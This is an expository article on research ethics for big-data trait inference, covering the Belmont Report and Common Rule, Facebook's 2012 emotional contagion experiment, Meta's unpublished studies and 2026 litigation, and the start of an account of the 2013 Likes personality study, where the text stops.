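# Inferring Personal Traits from Big Data: How It Differs from Product Testing, and Why Research Ethics May Not Cover It

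## How a product test differs from research on people

Websites and apps record what people look at, buy, write and abandon. Researchers call these records digital trace data. Companies routinely analyse them to make decisions about their own products, such as which page layout to keep. This is called product analytics. Machine learning can also use the same records to estimate things a person never disclosed, such as an illness or a political opinion, which is called trait inference. The records can also provide evidence about how people in general behave. US rules on research with people cover only some of this work. Much of the current debate starts from the fact that the officials who first wrote those rules had medical experiments in mind.

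An imaginary online shop has 100,000 customers and a log of their purchases. Its managers want to know which of two checkout pages loses fewer buyers, so they run a randomised experiment called an A/B test. Software sends each arriving customer to page A or page B at random, with equal probability, and an analyst counts how many in each group pay. On page A, 6,000 of 10,000 customers pay, compared with 6,200 of 10,000 on page B. If the pages were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 200 tests, so the shop keeps B. The analyst does not need to know why page B did better or who the customers are.

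The marketing department then wants a score for how likely each customer is to have diabetes. An analyst takes the few thousand customers who once answered a health survey, uses a program to find which purchases are associated with the illness, and applies the resulting formula to everybody else. Suppose 5% of customers have diabetes, and the model flags 90% of those who do and 10% of those who do not. For every 100,000 customers, it will flag 4,500 who have the illness and 9,500 who do not, so about two of every three people it flags do not have diabetes, even though it classifies 90% of customers correctly.

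Finally, an economist uses the log to write a paper on what kinds of people buy what. The economist finds that people who live alone buy more on impulse than people with families. This finding is about averages, so it can be right even though thousands of customers are exceptions.

Analysts have now used one log to make claims about a product, an individual (this customer probably has diabetes) and a population (people who live alone tend to behave like this).

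| | Checkout test | Diabetes score | Paper on buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claim is about | Two versions of one page | One particular customer | People who live alone, in general |
| How far and how long it should hold | In this shop, until the page or the clientele changes | For this customer, for as long as anyone keeps the score | In other shops and other years, unless the paper sets limits |
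| Who can check it | The shop, by running the test again | The customer, who usually never sees the score | Other researchers, if they can get comparable data |
| Whom it can harm | Customers who got the worse page | The customer, if an insurer or employer acts on the score, right or wrong | Anyone in the group, including people who never used the shop |

The columns overlap. If the shop's analysts publish the checkout result as evidence that people give up on long forms, they turn a product test into a population claim without changing the data. The diabetes score relies on a population claim about which purchases go with the illness. A product test can also be harmful, since page B may have won by hiding the delivery fee. Still, users seem to see a difference between a statistic and a score. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*,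 a paper on the ethics of studying public data, cite evidence that users accept monitoring of depression across a population far more readily than assessments of individuals.

### The Belmont Report and the line between research and practice

Paxton (2020), in *The Belmont Report in the Age of Big Data*, traces American research ethics to three episodes. Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners. In the Tuskegee study, from 1932 to 1972, researchers watched untreated syphilis progress in hundreds of poor African-American men who did not know they were in an experiment. In a study published in 1963, the psychologist Stanley Milgram deceived volunteers into believing they were giving painful electric shocks. This did far less harm, but it raised doubts about behavioural research too. Outcry over Tuskegee led Congress to create a national commission in 1974, which published its statement of principles,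 *The Belmont Report*, in 1979.

The commission set out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Informed consent follows from this principle. Beneficence means avoiding harm and making the benefits outweigh the harms as much as possible, so researchers have to weigh risks before they start. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from the results. The commission had in mind the poor ward patients of the 19th and early 20th centuries, who served as subjects while private patients got most of the improved care.

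The commission also had to decide which activities need review, so it distinguished research from practice. Practice covers interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client". Research is an activity designed to test a hypothesis, permit conclusions and so contribute to "generalizable knowledge", meaning findings that hold beyond the people studied. A surgeon who tries something new is not doing research just because it is new. But any activity that contains an element of research should be reviewed.

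In *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (2016), Metcalf and Crawford read the line between medical practice and research as a way of managing trust, because a patient assumes that the doctor is acting in the patient's interest and needs to know when the doctor is also running a study. A shop has no such relationship with its customers. Its checkout test is not practice in the commission's sense, because it aims to sell more, not solely to benefit the customer. It is hardly research either, since the managers want to know about one page. Metcalf and Crawford conclude that the distinction has no clear analogue in data science, where ordinary practice already consists of repeated research.

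Even in hospitals, the line between research and ordinary practice has had strange results. One team studied what happened when doctors had to follow a simple checklist of accepted precautions while inserting catheters in intensive care. Metcalf and Crawford recount that the checklist saved 1,500 lives and $200 million in 18 months, and that the team faced penalties for not getting consent from each patient and practitioner. If the hospitals had introduced the checklist without measuring anything, the research rules would not have applied.

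Michelle Meyer, a critic of the present rules whose work Metcalf and Crawford discuss, calls the habit of mind behind such cases the "A/B illusion". People scrutinize version B, the change that an experiment introduces, but not version A, because it was already there. If the shop moved every customer to page B overnight, few would call it unethical, though the shop would learn less about the effects than if it had first tried B on half of its customers. Meyer fears that rules from another scientific era will burden this kind of testing. Metcalf and Crawford accept that the rules fit A/B tests badly, but see that as a reason to write better ones, because they think fields earn the right to regulate themselves by agreeing to enforceable norms.

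### What the Common Rule covers

Principles are not binding by themselves, but the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, is. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the government issued its first regulations of this kind in 1974, and 15 departments and agencies adopted a uniform version in 1991. The rule works mainly through ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, which examine studies before they begin. A study needs IRB review only if it is "research" and involves "human subjects", both of which the Code of Federal Regulations defines in *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020).

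The rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It does not define "generalizable knowledge", and Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College, in its guidance, tells institutions to supply their own definition. The official commentary on the rule, quoted by Simmons University (2019), excludes biography, journalism and similar work about specific individuals. It includes an ethnographer's interviews because their purpose is to "reveal something about the community or group". By that reasoning, the economist's paper is research and the checkout test is not. The diabetes score is harder to classify because building and validating the model might produce general knowledge, but applying it to one customer produces knowledge about that customer. The definition of research therefore fits the individual prediction worst, although that prediction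 can hurt a particular person most directly.

A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator either obtains information through intervention or interaction and then uses it, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information. "Intervention" includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. Read literally, that describes showing someone page B in an A/B test. Data & Society's *Human-Subjects Protections and Big Data* (2015), a paper for a council of scholars on data ethics, treated it as an open question whether changing an algorithm in an A/B test is an intervention. The definition that regulators adopted two years later mentions neither algorithms nor A/B tests.

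The definition of "private information" includes behaviour in settings where people can reasonably expect that nobody is watching, and information that a person has provided for a specific purpose and expects to stay confidential, such as a medical record. An inferred illness fits neither description well, because the customer bought groceries and never provided a diagnosis. The word "includes" allows a board to count the inference as private anyway, but the text does not require it to.

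None of this applies to most companies, because the Common Rule governs research that a federal agency conducts or supports. Paxton gives two reasons why corporate work falls outside the rule. Most of it aims at something like a better user experience rather than generalisable knowledge, and a company that does seek such knowledge is still not covered if it spends its own money. Universities are different in practice, since most institutions that regularly take federal funds send all their studies to a review board, whoever pays. Work between a university and a company involves both regimes, as in the 2014 controversy over Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions.

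The rule exempts some secondary use of data, meaning use for a purpose other than the one for which the data were collected. The University of Pittsburgh reproduces the exemption in *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*. Research on identifiable private information is exempt if the information is publicly available, or if the investigator records it so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, does not contact them and does not re-identify them. The board usually still does a light check of exempt research. Paxton notes that publicly available information generally includes data for sale, as long as anyone may buy them.

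How a study of the shop's log is regulated depends on what happens to the customers' names, even though the analysis may be identical. If a university researcher receives the log with the names and keeps them, the study faces a proper review. If the researcher receives the names and deletes them, the study can be exempt. If the shop deletes the names before sending the file, the data are outside the rule altogether, according to *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. A researcher who never sees a name could still return a diabetes score for customer 48,213, and the shop would know who that is.

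The revised rule, published in January 2017 and now known as the 2018 Common Rule, did not change this. In 2015, regulators had proposed moving much research on public data from light review to none, through a new category of "excluded" activities. They had also proposed extending the rule to clinical trials without federal funding. UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule* lists both among the dropped proposals, so research on public data remained exempt and the rule still did not reach privately funded research. The revision did widen the exemption to data that do not yet exist when a study begins. It also added the word "generates" to the definition of a human subject and committed agencies to re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years.

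The substance of the Common Rule has not changed since then. In October 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its *Final Rule Amending Subparts B, C, D 45 CFR Part 46* (2024), which made only non-substantive changes to neighbouring parts of the regulations and did not change the Common Rule itself. The eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's continuously updated online edition, showed the same sections in June 2026. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described the 2018 version as the law. It also listed as matters for Congress whether that version protects people well enough when researchers use identifiable data to develop AI, and whether AI has made supposedly anonymous data too easy to trace.

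### Where data come from and what people do with them

Metcalf and Crawford wrote while the 2015 proposals were pending, and part of their complaint is out of date because the proposed category with no review never became law. Their main argument still applies. They point out that the rules rest on an unstated assumption that the risk to a person depends on what kind of data a researcher obtains and how, not on what the researcher does next. On this view, public data have already done whatever harm they can, so reusing them is safe. But the premise of big data analysis is that combining old records produces new knowledge, which can bring new risks. A study that is plainly about humans can therefore create such risks without counting as "human-subjects research" under the rules.

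They give the example of New York's taxi regulator, which in 2013 released records of 173 million rides with the drivers' licence numbers scrambled. Outsiders soon unscrambled the numbers, and could then work out a driver's yearly income and guess at a home address. One analyst showed how to find the likely homes of people who visited strip clubs. Another used stops at prayer times to speculate about which drivers were devout Muslims, though no driver had disclosed a religion.

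That case is better evidence about data than about ethics boards. Metcalf and Crawford concede that proper scrambling would have made the drivers much harder to identify. The Common Rule also would not cover a private analyst using a public file, however its exemptions were worded. Their other main case is more relevant to the rule's logic. In 2016 a group of researchers used geographic profiling, a police technique for locating serial offenders, to test whether the anonymous artist Banksy was a man whom a newspaper had already named. They searched electoral rolls for his and his wife's addresses and compared them with the locations of the artworks. In an ethical note, the researchers said they had used only public data out of respect for the family's privacy. An independent ethics board had reviewed the study. Metcalf and Crawford could not see the board's reasoning but think it probably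 approved the study because the data were public. If so, more review would have changed nothing, because the board was judging the study by where its data came from.

Many researchers think that review boards already ask too much. Data & Society collects their complaints, many of them from social scientists who resent rules designed for medicine. Troy Duster and colleagues objected in 1979 that a field study of racial discrimination in housing would be impossible if every landlord had to consent, because asking would warn the people being studied. Robert Dingwall has argued that advance regulation of most social research does more harm than good. In 2014, a National Academies panel wanted public data to fall outside human-subjects research if the people who produced the data had no reasonable belief that it revealed private behaviour, and the researchers had no contact with them. This is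 more careful than exempting all public data because it depends on what people expected, though it still doesn't address what an analyst might infer.

Paxton argues that the Belmont principles are broad enough for research in any medium, so digital research has not outgrown them, and the challenge is applying them. Only about 2% of users read terms of service, so accepting those terms is not enough to satisfy respect for persons. Researchers should ask people to opt in, or at least remind them often that they can leave. Beneficence calls for collecting less data, since any stored data could be breached. Justice requires researchers to ask which groups will bear the risk of a finding, including members of those groups who are not in the dataset. This last requirement addresses the harm in the right-hand column of the table, which a rule about individual subjects misses.

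This is a persuasive defence of the principles, but it does not refute Metcalf and Crawford's case against the regulation. Paxton cites them with approval, and grants that when a dataset does not count as human-subjects research, the individual researcher decides whether using it is ethical. Broad principles also leave a lot of room for disagreement. Pennekamp and colleagues looked at three teams, one of them their own, that had searched the source files of papers on the preprint server arXiv for passwords, private comments and other leftovers. All three teams worked with the same public files and wrote ethics statements, but they reached different conclusions about whether to release their search tools and whether they could follow the links they found.

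Practice elsewhere is looser. Pennekamp and colleagues cite a survey of 727 Reddit studies in which only 13.9% mentioned any ethics review, mostly to record an exemption, though some of the others may have had a review without mentioning it. In another survey, 61.2% of Twitter users did not know that researchers use tweets, and 64.9% thought researchers should not use them without permission. Pennekamp and colleagues advise treating public availability as the starting point of ethical reasoning, but under the Common Rule's exemption the reasoning often stops there.

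### The advisory committee on AI

The government's own advisers came close to the same view. In July 2022, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised the head of HHS on these regulations, approved recommendations that HHS published as *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*. HHS had asked when collecting data for AI counts as work "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". SACHRP answered that it easily counts when the collection is part of a research proposal. But AI developers often use medical records or social media posts gathered for other reasons. Gathering those was not research, and the later use often falls under the exemption for secondary use. The committee did not call this approach wrong, but it observed that the exemptions predate big data and were not designed for it, so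 "much AI research is compliant but not necessarily adequately protective".

The answer depends on who collected the data and why, which is the test that Metcalf and Crawford object to. It also gives no criterion for telling when training a model is product development and when it is science, so a shop's analysts, or a university team working with them, could not use it to classify the diabetes model.

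SACHRP said that even an AI study covered by the rule would probably count as minimal risk, get an expedited review and qualify for a waiver of consent. It also said that most boards would not consider harms to groups, because the rule tells them to disregard the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. One aim of machine learning is to find out things that people have not disclosed, and the committee asked whether researchers who can reconstruct a person's sensitive details without the name are creating "virtual subjects", whom they can study without regulation and with no meaningful difference from studying the real person.

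The committee, SACHRP, urged the Secretary to reconsider whether identifiability is still a useful limit on protection, to define public and private information more explicitly, and to find ways to hear from groups that AI research is likely to affect. The definitions have not changed, and the committee ended on March 31, 2025, according to HHS.

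## Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

In January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users for a week to find out whether the emotions in friends' posts affected what people wrote. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, ran the experiment and published the results in PNAS in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. They described the experiment as one of Facebook's constant tests of its feed, in this case of whether emotional posts are more engaging. They also presented it as evidence about how human emotions spread. It was therefore both a product test and the basis for a population claim, and people disagreed fiercely about which rules should have applied to it.

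### What the experiment measured

A Facebook user's friends usually post more than the user could read, so an algorithm chooses what appears in the News Feed. Kramer and colleagues added a second filter, which used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words from fixed lists. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from the positive list, and as negative if it contained at least one from the negative list. Each time the feed loaded for one group of users, the filter gave each positive post a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted, depending on the user's ID number. For another group, it omitted negative posts in the same way. Users could still find the omitted posts on their friends' pages, and a post omitted once might appear the next time the feed loaded.

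Losing posts might change people's behaviour whatever the posts contained, so each experimental group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. Two control groups were needed because 46.8% of all posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% contained a negative one. Hiding a tenth of the positive posts therefore removed 4.68% of the feed, compared with 2.24% for the negative posts. In each of the four groups, about 155,000 people posted at least once during the week. LIWC counted the emotional words in their 3 million posts (122 million words in total), and the researchers did not read any of the text.

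| Compared with the control group | Users who saw fewer positive posts | Users who saw fewer negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words, as a share of all words | Down 0.1 percentage points | Up 0.06 points |
| Negative words, as a share of all words | Up 0.04 points | Down 0.07 points |
| Total words written | 96.7% as many | 99.7% as many |

The changes in emotional wording were tiny. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so a drop of 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, means roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. Kramer and colleagues also reported a Cohen's d of 0.02, meaning that the difference between the two groups' averages was 2% of the typical spread between individuals. If word use follows a bell curve, a random person who saw fewer positive posts would have written less positively than a random person in the control group about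 50.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With more than 300,000 people in the comparison, even a gap this small is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Kramer and colleagues acknowledged that the effects were small but argued that they matter at Facebook's scale. Even an effect of d = 0.001, the smallest they reported, would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. The value 0.001 looks like a misprint, since the test statistic reported with it implies a d of about 0.01. The argument about scale holds with either value, as long as the experiment really measured emotions.

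### From typed words to spreading emotions

The researchers didn't ask users how they felt. Kramer and colleagues point out that LIWC counts correlate with self-reported and physiological measures of wellbeing. But the program doesn't account for context, so it counts "I am not happy" as positive. Such errors affect the experimental and control groups alike, so they can't explain the difference between the groups, but they make it harder to interpret. Someone who sees fewer posts about weddings and new jobs may also write "congratulations" less often without feeling any worse.

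Kramer and colleagues answered that imitation alone could not explain all the results in the table. People who saw fewer positive posts also used more negative words, even though the individual posts they saw were no more negative than usual. The argument is good, but it relies on the paper's weakest results. The paper gives a probability below 0.003 that chance alone would produce such a rise in positive words among people who saw fewer negative posts, but the test statistic beside it, 2.19, corresponds to about 0.03. The rise in negative words is statistically stronger, but it may not reflect a change of mood. People also adjust their tone to the company they are in, and someone may hold back a complaint while everyone else is celebrating.

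For emotions to spread through a network, Ann's posts have to affect Ben, and Ben's posts then have to affect Carla, who does not know Ann. The experiment measured only the first step. Positive words made up a little over 5% of what the average user wrote, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points is a fall of about 2%. If hiding around half of the positive posts in a feed produces a 2% change, and people respond in proportion to what they see, then a 2% change in the positive words used by all of Carla's friends would change her own use by less than 0.1%, and the effect would nearly vanish after two steps.

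*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rainfall to look for contagion without altering anyone's feed. Rain makes people's posts gloomier, but rain in one city does not fall on their friends in another. If those friends' posts also become gloomier, the posts from the rainy city are a plausible cause. Coviello and colleagues estimated that for every person whom rain affects directly, it changes the emotional expression of one or two others, a much larger effect than Facebook's experiment suggests. Kramer also co-authored this paper, which came out three months before the feed experiment and drew no comparable outcry.

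In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) explicitly wanted to avoid manipulating people. They sampled Twitter users at random during one week of September 2014 and compared the tweets each person had just seen with a baseline. Before posting something negative, people had seen about 4% more negative content than the baseline, and before posting something positive, they had seen a similar amount more positive content. This fits contagion, but it would also happen if a football team lost and all its fans complained at once. The Facebook experiment rules out that explanation because software assigned people to groups at random.

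Together, these studies support the claim that people's wording moves slightly towards that of their friends. The feed experiment cannot show that moods pass from person to person across a whole network. Its largest effect was on how much people wrote, since users who saw fewer positive posts produced 3.3% fewer words. That may have been the most useful finding for a company that depends on people posting.

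### How the study passed review

In *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik identifies two main complaints in the outcry after publication: that users had consented only to Facebook's standard terms, and that no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics.

Kramer and colleagues wrote that all users agree to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they open an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". The version in force during the experiment dated from September 2011 and is among the documents that the law professor James Grimmelmann collected in *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014). The journalist Kashmir Hill reported in *Forbes* that this version did not mention research, and that Facebook added the word four months after the experiment. An earlier mention would have made little difference to what users understood,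 since hardly anyone reads such policies.

The lack of ethical review has a more complicated explanation. The Common Rule did not bind Facebook because it was a private company spending its own money. Cornell did have an ethics board, but the authors told PNAS that the board considered the project outside its remit because Facebook had conducted the experiment "for internal purposes". Cornell gave a slightly different reason in its public statement, reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*. The board had concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in research on humans because he had access only to the results and never to the data. Retraction Watch reported a third version from Susan Fiske, the psychologist who had edited the paper for the journal. She referred to a "pre-existing dataset" and said the data had presumably existed before the researchers applied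 to the board, though she did not want to second-guess its decision.

It is odd to call this data a pre-existing dataset, because Facebook created it by running the experiment that the paper reported. The term makes more sense for hospital records that doctors made while treating patients. The paper also credits all three authors with designing the research, whereas Cornell described the academics' part before the results came in as "initial discussions". If those discussions shaped the design, the Cornell researchers were involved before the data existed. Cornell's reasoning about access still follows the rule's definition of a human subject, but it makes review depend on who operates the filter. If Hancock had operated an identical filter from Cornell, the board would have had to review the study, even though users would have experienced the same thing.

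In July 2014 PNAS attached a warning to the paper, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, by its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma. He noted that the journal expects authors to follow the Common Rule, under which asking for consent and letting people opt out are best practice in most cases. Facebook had no obligation to follow the rule, and the rule did not stop the authors from using Facebook's data. Verma defended the decision to publish, based on what the authors had told the editors, but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and opting out. The journal did not retract the paper, and Verma did not dispute its findings.

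Ethics boards still use reasoning like Cornell's. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* (2024) tested adverts for Covid-19 vaccination in six countries with Meta's A/B testing tool. The University of Texas at Austin's board exempted the study and did not require consent, because Meta dealt with the individuals and the researchers saw only aggregate statistics. Comparing public health adverts is much less troubling than hiding friends' posts, and this time a board did review the plan. But the same argument about access would apply equally to a riskier experiment.

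### The A/B illusion

In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), Michelle Meyer argued that much of the criticism of Facebook was a case of the A/B illusion. Before the experiment, some people worried that friends' cheerful posts made readers feel inadequate, and others that gloomy posts brought readers down. Facebook's algorithm was already choosing posts for hundreds of millions of people, and nobody knew which worry was justified. On this view, the people in the experiment faced no clearly greater risk than other users, and studying them was a way to find out how large the risk was.

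Meyer and colleagues later ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to test whether the illusion exists, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). In one scenario, which resembles the hospital checklist case, a hospital director wants doctors to remember safety precautions when they insert a catheter. Some participants read that the director printed the precautions on the doctors' badges, and others that the director hung them on a poster. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to the badge or the poster and planned to adopt whichever saved more lives. Participants considered each policy appropriate on its own but the experiment less so. The researchers found the same pattern in several of the nine areas they studied, which ranged from driverless cars to poverty relief. The pattern was no weaker among participants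 with more education or scientific literacy.

The researchers found no single explanation for participants' objections to the experiment. Some participants seemed to think a director needs consent to impose a policy on half of the patients, but not to impose it on all of them. Others seemed to assume experts already know what works, so an experiment only deprives half of the patients of the better option.

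In *Critical Condition* (2020), a set of six studies on experiments by companies, Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn concluded instead that people object to bad policies and have no particular objection to testing. When participants found every policy in an experiment acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they disliked one of the policies, they disliked the experiment somewhat less than that policy.

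The same three researchers also proposed a statistical explanation for Meyer's results in a 2019 letter to PNAS. Suppose that half of the participants give the badge 5 out of 5 and the poster 1, while the other half do the opposite. Each policy then averages 3. If everybody judges an experiment by the part they like least, everybody gives it 1. The experiment's average is then far below that of either policy, although no participant rates it lower than the policy they like least. Meyer's team replied with studies in which each participant rated both policies and the experiment. Many participants rated the experiment below the policy they liked least, which the letter's explanation cannot account for.

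Mazar and colleagues repeated one of the original studies and ran six modified versions, and concluded in 2023 that aversion to experiments "is neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, objected that the exact repetition had reproduced the effect perfectly, while the modified versions had changed a lot at once, such as using six ratings instead of one and asking participants to judge several hospitals. The effect seems to be real in some scenarios, but small changes in the question may weaken it or make it disappear.

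It is less clear that the illusion explains the anger at Facebook. Meyer's experiments compare two policies that people find unobjectionable. But few users would want Facebook to permanently hide their friends' good news, so the anger also fits Mislavsky and colleagues' account, in which people object to the policy. Meyer's argument is stronger when applied to the ordinary feed, which few people had criticised for hiding posts, even though it also did so every day.

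Metcalf and Crawford's case for better rules does not depend on how this dispute turns out. Even if Meyer is right that people wrongly ignore existing practice, they could correct the error by examining that practice more closely instead of exempting the test.

*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* advises health researchers that comparing messages on a social media platform usually carries minimal risk, even though the users do not consent. For sensitive or deceptive experiments, it recommends using a website the researchers control, where they can ask for consent beforehand or explain the experiment afterwards.

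### Facebook's internal review

In October 2014 Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, admitted that the company had been unprepared for the reaction and announced new research guidelines, more training and a review panel. Two Facebook employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the resulting system in *Evolving the IRB* (2016). A manager who knows the subject looks at each proposal first and can approve straightforward work. More sensitive proposals go to a group of employees with expertise in areas including law, policy and the research subject. The reviewers ask how the study will benefit society, users and Facebook, whether it could do harm, whether it matches what people expect, and whether it protects their information.

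Facebook's review process was broader than the Common Rule in one respect, because reviewers could examine a study regardless of who created the data or whether anyone would publish the results. The question about people's expectations would also have been the hardest for the contagion experiment to satisfy. But a federal ethics board must include at least one member from outside the institution, while Facebook staffed its review with its own employees and could change the process at any time. Outsiders also had no regular way to see which studies the reviewers rejected.

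In a 2014 article in *Nature*, Meyer and several other bioethicists warned that the backlash would lead companies to run social experiments in secret, because a company criticized for publishing its results can keep them to itself. Ethics review does not prevent this, since it covers how researchers treat participants and leaves the company to decide what to publish.

### Research that Meta did not publish

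In September 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked thousands of pages of Facebook's internal reports and messages, which the *Wall Street Journal* used for a series of articles. According to one internal presentation, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook answered that the *Journal* had taken the research out of context. On 11 of the 12 problems in the presentation, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said that Instagram helped than said that it made things worse. Both sides were quoting the girls' opinions, which do not show how the same girls would have felt without Instagram.

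Facebook could also run experiments. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a draft discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, describes a 2019 initiative to make like counts less visible. The stated aim was to relieve teenagers' stress about how many likes they get, though internal documents suggest that the company also hoped to improve its reputation. The project began as a decision about one feature, but psychologists and parents also care whether public scores make teenagers anxious.

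The most disputed study is Project Mercury, from 2020. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reported how lawyers for American school districts described it in a November 2025 court filing. Facebook's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of giving up Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, the company then called off further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about Facebook. One staff researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another compared staying silent about the findings to tobacco companies concealing what they knew about cigarettes. The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its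 products harmed teenage girls.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". Fast Company reported his more detailed explanation about "expectation effects". Participants know they have stopped using Facebook, and those who already believe it is bad for them may expect to feel better and answer the survey accordingly.

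This is a real weakness, and any study that asks people to quit probably shares it. The 2012 experiment avoided it by not telling users that anything had changed, which is also why they could not consent. But possible expectation effects are a reason to run a better study, and according to the filing, Meta did not run one. Hunt Allcott and colleagues had already published similar findings in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They paid a random group of users to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in their self-reported wellbeing. Mercury's results would have added to this published literature and carried unusual weight because they came from Facebook itself.

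Mercury's findings would also have complicated the contagion paper's message. Kramer and colleagues had presented their results as evidence against the theory that friends' happy posts make people feel worse through social comparison, and Mercury seemed to support that theory. The two studies can both be right, because the contagion experiment showed people fewer happy posts for a week and counted the emotional words they wrote, while Mercury had people leave Facebook and surveyed them about their feelings. But the public saw only the more reassuring study until a lawsuit revealed the other.

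Researchers outside the company mostly have to work with weaker evidence. Hancock, who co-wrote the contagion study, led a 2022 review of 226 studies that found almost no correlation, 0.01, between social media use and a combined measure of wellbeing. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, in a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026), object that the combined measure hides correlations of 0.18 with anxiety and 0.13 with depression in the same review. The larger correlation accounts for only about 3% of the differences in anxiety between people, and neither shows whether social media causes anxiety or anxious people use more of it. Haidt and Rausch also cite Meta's own study of more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, 78% of whom said that social media worsens depressive disorders in their patients. These clinicians mostly see people who are already unwell, so their opinions,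 though informed, can't settle the question of cause either.

### The lawsuits in 2026

Lawsuits made several of these findings public. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) describes a federal proceeding that has gathered thousands of cases since 2022. One allegation is that Meta designed its apps to keep minors hooked despite what its own researchers had told it. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In August, the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

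Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, which ended the California trial in its second week. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) lists proposed terms that include a daily time limit for children, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on features such as like counts, which Facebook had tested hiding seven years earlier. The listed terms would change the product, but none would require Meta to publish its research.

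At another trial that August, a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its research. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that the analyst had learned from a famous leak that outsiders would misinterpret and misrepresent it. The reaction to the 2012 experiment gives this argument some support. But if Meta keeps both the data and the results private, nobody outside the company can check whether its interpretation is any better.

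The school districts' litigation was still producing documents in October 2026. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reported that Meta had rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health and set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Haidt. Some researchers who disagree with Haidt soon had to defend their independence. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, quotes the psychologist Candice Odgers and the statistician Andrew Gelman, who both said that Meta had never approached them about it. Heer thinks Haidt's evidence may well be weaker than Haidt believes, but that the documents have made this much harder to discuss.

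## Predicting personality from Facebook Likes, and Cambridge Analytica

The contagion experiment altered what users saw and produced averages over hundreds of thousands of people. At about the same time, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tried to infer what individual users were like, without changing anything on Facebook. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* used Likes, the clicks with which people show approval of a band, brand, slogan or anything else with a Facebook page. Likes were public by default then, and they resemble the records that shops, search engines and card companies keep.

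### How Likes become a prediction

The researchers first needed people whose traits they already knew. In 2007, Stillwell had created myPersonality, a Facebook app that gave people a personality questionnaire and their scores. Stillwell and Kosinski (2015), in *myPersonality Project website*, report that six million people took one of its questionnaires, that about 40% of users opted in to donating their Facebook data, and that the app never recorded data about users' friends. The 2013 study used 58,466 American volunteers with an average of 170 Likes each. Twenty questions measured the "Big Five" personality traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. The researchers got other facts from volunteers' profiles, optional surveys and a short intelligence test.

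The researchers then built a table with a row for each user and a column for each Like, with a 1 where the user had that Like and a 0 elsewhere. They dropped users with fewer than two Likes and Likes with fewer than 20 users, which left 55,814 columns. Only about 0.3% of the cells contained a 1.

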